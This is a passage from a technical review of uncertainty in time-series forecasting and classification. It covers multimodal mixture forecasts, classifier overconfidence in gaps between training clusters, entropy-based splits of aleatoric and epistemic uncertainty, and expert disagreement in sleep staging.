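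For $\alpha=1.4$, the series has a 74 per cent probability of reaching about 1.23 times its current level in two steps. Otherwise it falls back towards zero. The mean forecast is about 0.92 times the current level, which matches neither outcome.

Dumitrescu and colleagues estimated the process from 300 observations and trained the mixture network on 2,000 values simulated from the estimate. They compared it with four other methods of estimating the predictive distribution, all recalibrated in the same way, and judged from plots whether two peaks appeared. The mixture network produced separate peaks for continuation and collapse at both very high and very low starting values. Two methods designed for such processes produced narrow, irregular peaks near the current value. A general machine-learning method also put most of the probability near the current value, without a clear second peak.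 A kernel method found a second peak for low starting values, but its shape was unstable.

The researchers also generated a long series from the network's one-step forecasts and re-estimated the process from it. The coefficient was 0.905, close to the true 0.9, but $\alpha$ was 1.59 instead of 1.4, which suggests that the generated shocks were not extreme enough, even though the researchers had replaced the Gaussian peaks with skewed, heavy-tailed ones and given extra weight to extreme values in training. The network also learns from simulations, so errors in the process that the researchers fitted first can carry over to its two peaks.

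#### Several series or several times

Mixtures become harder to use when several series can each follow more than one path. *Probabilistic Circuits for Irregular Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (Klötergens, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi, 2026) uses four independent series that each go either up or down. A mixture over all four needs 16 components, one for each of the $2^4$ combinations.

They tested MOSES, a mixture model that shapes the distribution of each value with a *normalizing flow*, a chain of invertible transformations. It failed to find the branches with 10 components, which is too few, and also with 16, which is enough in principle. The researchers attribute the second failure to training, which can settle on a poor solution when there are many components.

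Their own model, CircuITS, recovered the branches with two components per series. It is a *probabilistic circuit*, which builds a joint distribution from products and weighted sums. A product combines a branch of one series with a branch of another, and a weighted sum mixes several products. Two series with two branches each give four products. CircuITS reduces these to two weighted sums before it adds the next series, so the computation doesn't double with each added series.

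This reduction limits what the model can represent, because the earlier series can influence a later one only through those two sums. If three series had eight joint patterns, each with a different effect on a fourth, two components could not represent them all. CircuITS also gave better joint likelihoods than MOSES on five real datasets, but these are averages over all forecasts and don't separately measure how it performs on ambiguous histories.

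A similar problem arises when predicting one series at several times. Suppose the series stays on the same branch for two hours, so the outcomes are near (−1, −1) or (+1, +1). Sampling each hour separately from its correct two-peaked distribution would make half of the sampled paths jump between branches.

A Gaussian copula, which links the two hours through a single correlation, reduces the jumps but doesn't remove them. With a correlation of 0.9, about 14 per cent of paths still change branch. A correlation close to 1 would prevent this, but it would also make the small noise at the two hours almost identical, even if the actual noise is independent.

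The Gaussian mixture copula of Klötergens and colleagues, introduced in the previous section, avoids this because its components can have different centres, one for each branch. In a pendulum demonstration, it generated coherent swings, while a Gaussian copula generated incoherent ones. However, its component weights can depend only on the observed history, not on the times the user asks about.

None of these models detects when an input falls in a gap in the training data. A mixture network outputs peaks for every input, but training does not constrain their number or position where there are no outcomes, so the network still needs a separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) compared many kinds of probabilistic forecaster and found that no single approach was best in every setting.

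### Why a classifier confuses a gap with an ambiguous input

Classifiers output a probability for each class, so they can represent an ambiguous input without a mixture. If the training cases at some input are split evenly between two classes, the correct output is 50 per cent for each. But classifiers also output probabilities in the gaps between clusters of training data, where they have no training cases to support them.

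Take a logistic model with one input and two equally large classes, one clustered at −1 and the other at +1:

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-wx}}$$

With a slope $w$ of 10, the model gives the second class a probability of 95 per cent at $x=0.3$, deep in the gap. The probability is 50 per cent only at the boundary, $x=0$, where the output is identical to the one for an ambiguous input. It lies between 5 and 95 per cent in only 29 per cent of the gap. If −1 stood for calm markets and +1 for crashes, the model would confidently classify a moderately turbulent window as a crash.

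Longer training makes this worse. The average loss at both clusters is $\ln(1+e^{-w})$, which falls as the slope $w$ increases, so no finite slope minimizes it. The loss is about 0.000045 at a slope of 10 and 0.000000002 at a slope of 20. Accuracy is perfect at both slopes, but confidence at $x=0.3$ rises from 95.3 to 99.8 per cent.

The slope grows slowly because the gradient shrinks with the loss. With plain gradient descent, reaching a slope of 20 takes about 22,000 times as long as reaching 10. A penalty on squared weights stops the growth at a finite slope, but then the strength of the penalty, rather than the data in the clusters, determines the confidence in the gap.

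*Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (Belaid, Rabus and Hüllermeier, 2026) calls a model that outputs one set of class probabilities a *first-order predictor*. Such a model can represent aleatoric uncertainty but not doubt about whether its probabilities are right. A *second-order predictor*, such as an ensemble, gives a distribution over possible sets of probabilities and can represent both.

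### When to wait for more of a series

The difference matters in *early classification*, where a model has to choose a class before a series is complete. *End-to-end Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Environments* (2026) defines the task as deciding at each time step, from the values so far, whether to predict a class or wait for the next value.

Suppose two equally common classes are identical for the first 30 steps and then diverge. A prediction at the start is wrong half the time. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.01 for each step of delay, predicting immediately has an average penalty of 0.5, while waiting 30 steps for the right answer has a penalty of 0.3. Waiting is worthwhile if the series diverge in fewer than 50 steps. More training series would not improve the early prediction, but they would help estimate more precisely when waiting is worthwhile.

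We can treat the opening of a time series as a complete but ambiguous input, or as part of a longer input whose later values are missing. In the second case, a natural way to decide whether to wait for more values is to use hard confidence, the probability that a prediction will stay the same once the missing values are known.

*Supraglacial Lake Fate Is Knowable Long Before the Season Ends* (2026) describes four families of methods for classifying a time series before it is complete. Some add a stopping rule to an ordinary classifier. TEASER, for example, assigns a class once its predictions agree at a fixed number of consecutive decision points. Others minimise a combined penalty for errors and delay, learn the stopping rule together with the classifier, or use conformal methods to limit the accuracy lost by stopping early. Most apply the same policy to every series in a dataset, although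 some classes become recognisable much earlier than others.

A stopping rule based on confidence works for an ambiguous opening if the classifier has learned to output 50 per cent there. But an opening that falls in a gap between training clusters can trigger the rule too soon. If successive openings gave inputs of 0.3, 0.32 and 0.35, the logistic model with a slope of 10 would choose the same class each time with at least 95 per cent confidence. It would do so because its slope is steep, not because it had trained on series with similar openings.

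### Splitting the entropy

The entropy of an ensemble's average prediction, or *total entropy*, is the sum of the mutual information defined earlier and the *expected entropy*, which is the average entropy of the members' individual predictions.

Researchers usually treat the expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), this split is standard for choosing examples to label and for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

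An ensemble should distinguish an ambiguous input from one in a gap between training clusters. At an ambiguous input, every well-trained member gives each class a probability of about 50 per cent, so the expected entropy is 0.69 nats and the mutual information is zero. In a gap, the members should be confident but disagree. Suppose two logistic models with a slope of 10 have their boundaries at −0.5 and +0.5. At $x=0$, one gives a probability of 99.3 per cent and the other 0.7 per cent. The total entropy is again 0.69 nats, but 0.65 of it is mutual information.

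This works only while the members' boundaries differ. The cluster closer to a model's boundary has the higher loss, so training pushes the boundary away from it. With two equally large clusters, long training moves every member's boundary towards 0, which is the classifier form of ensemble collapse. All members then give 50 per cent at 0, as they would for an ambiguous input. At each other point in the gap, they agree on the class and are almost certain of it.

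#### Limits that come from the formula

Mutual information can also be high when the average prediction is exactly right. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as the KL divergence of the predicted probabilities from the true ones. If half the members of an ensemble predict a rise with probability 1 and the other half predict a fall with probability 1, the mutual information is the highest possible for two classes. But if rises and falls are equally likely, the average prediction is correct and the epistemic uncertainty, by this definition, is zero.

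They also prove that no function of a single prediction can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If the predicted probabilities are exactly right, the divergence is zero. But the model could give the same probabilities when the true outcome is always the class it considers least likely, and then the divergence is at least $\ln K$ for $K$ classes.

This difficulty disappears if every input has one correct answer. The divergence is then the negative log-probability of that answer, so it must be high when a prediction is spread over several classes. This is why uncertainty measures can do well on ordinary benchmarks and fail on ambiguous data. Tomov and colleagues confirmed the failure on questions with several valid answers, using how often facts appear together in text to estimate the answers' true probabilities. Existing measures for language models, including ensembles, ranked the answers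 by epistemic uncertainty little better than chance.

The number of ensemble members imposes another limit. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, studied which combinations of expected entropy and mutual information a finite ensemble can produce. Suppose an ensemble gives one of two classes an average probability of 2 per cent, so its total entropy is 0.098 nats. With that average fixed, the mutual information is highest when one member assigns as much probability to that class as possible and the others assign it none.

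| Members | Highest probability from one member | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 0.065 | 0.033 | 34% |
| 20 | 40% | 0.034 | 0.064 | 66% |
| 50 | 100% | 0 | 0.098 | 100% |

In a five-member ensemble, at least two-thirds of the entropy therefore counts as aleatoric, whatever its real source. Christensen and colleagues prove their description of this limit for two classes and conjecture that it holds for more. The limit matters most for large networks, which tend to make very confident predictions.

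#### Tests on trained classifiers

The same researchers trained ensembles and dropout networks on small photographs and handwritten digits, leaving out three of the ten classes. They tested which part of the entropy, mutual information or expected entropy, better identified images from the missing classes. Expected entropy often did better, although mutual information should have, since the networks had never seen these classes. As the networks grew from 4 million to 41 million weights, mutual information's share of the entropy fell to about 20 per cent. Larger ensembles raised that share and detected the missing classes better, but did not clearly improve the separation between the two parts.

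Other work has found the same overlap. *Position* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues in which aleatoric measures detected unfamiliar inputs better than epistemic ones. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports that the two kinds of measure had a rank correlation of at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10 in that benchmark. In its own test, the paper found a correlation of 0.985 with a pretrained network and 0.312 with one trained from scratch, so the overlap depends strongly on how the network learned its features.

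Splitting the variance of each class label instead of the entropy may remove some of these problems. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* does this partly because mutual information is not always highest under complete ignorance. If one of two ensemble members gives a class a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, the total variance of 0.25 splits into 0.09 aleatoric and 0.16 epistemic. But if both give 0.5, the epistemic part is zero under either formula, so neither can recover disagreement that training has removed.

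These tests used new classes, not inputs between clusters of familiar ones. Ordinary labels also don't show the correct split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, so Wizgall and colleagues generated the outcomes in their 2026 benchmark from known functions. Researchers can also collect several labels for each input. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) does this for photographs of faces. It compares expected entropy with annotator disagreement, and mutual information with image corruption.

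### Sleep recordings that experts score differently

Sleep research offers a similar test for time series. Experts divide a night's recording into 30-second periods and label each as wakefulness, REM sleep or one of three other stages, N1 to N3. Two public datasets contain such recordings, DOD-H from 25 healthy people and DOD-O from 55 people with sleep apnoea. Five experts scored each recording. According to counts in *Personalized Scorer Modeling* (2026), all five agreed on 59 per cent of the periods in DOD-H and 57 per cent in DOD-O. For N1, the lightest stage, they agreed on only 12 per cent in both datasets.

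*SLEEPYLAND* (Dei Rossi, Metaldi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an ensemble could predict where the experts disagreed. The ensemble's members used three network architectures and different combinations of brain and eye signals, and none had trained on these two datasets. The researchers measured the entropy of the average prediction and the distances between the members' predictions. The scores below give the probability that a period on which experts disagreed ranks above one on which they agreed.

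| Predictor of expert disagreement | Healthy people | People with sleep apnoea |
|---|---|---|
| Total entropy | 0.814 | 0.751 |
| Disagreement between networks | 0.808 | 0.816 |
| Both | 0.823 | 0.828 |

Disagreement between networks was about as good a guide to ambiguity in the signal as entropy was for healthy people, and a better one for people with sleep apnoea. It should not have been such a good guide if it measured only epistemic uncertainty. Entropy rose most near transitions between sleep stages, while away from transitions, expert disagreement was associated mainly with disagreement between the networks.

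This is only indirect evidence against the entropy split, because Dei Rossi and colleagues used total entropy and distances instead of expected entropy and mutual information. Some periods may also be both ambiguous and unfamiliar. N1 makes up only about 6 per cent of the periods, so if it was similarly rare in training, the networks had fewer examples of the stage that experts find hardest. The networks were also trained on data from other sleep laboratories, so their disagreement may partly reflect differences in equipment or patients.

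Ambiguity also affects how we judge a model's errors. *Fully-automated sleep staging* (2026) reports a test in which a second expert rescored 31 recordings without seeing the first expert's labels or the model's. The researchers chose 21 of these because the model had agreed poorly with the first expert. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.54 between the two experts, 0.59 between the model and the first expert, and 0.58 between the model and the second. For periods where the experts agreed, the model's kappa with them was 0.74. Much of the apparent model error on these difficult recordings was therefore disagreement that also occurs between experts.

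Training on all the experts' votes can help a classifier represent this. If three experts choose N1 and two choose N2, the target becomes 60 per cent N1 and 40 per cent N2 instead of N1 alone. *Representing and Detecting Label Ambiguity in IMU-Based Exercise Evaluation* (2026) applied the idea to exercise repetitions recorded with motion sensors. On all four datasets, models trained on label distributions identified the two relevant classes of an ambiguous repetition better than models trained on single labels, except when the threshold for calling a repetition ambiguous was high. The paper suggests this is because single labels give nearly identical borderline repetitions contradictory targets, while distributions give them similar ones.
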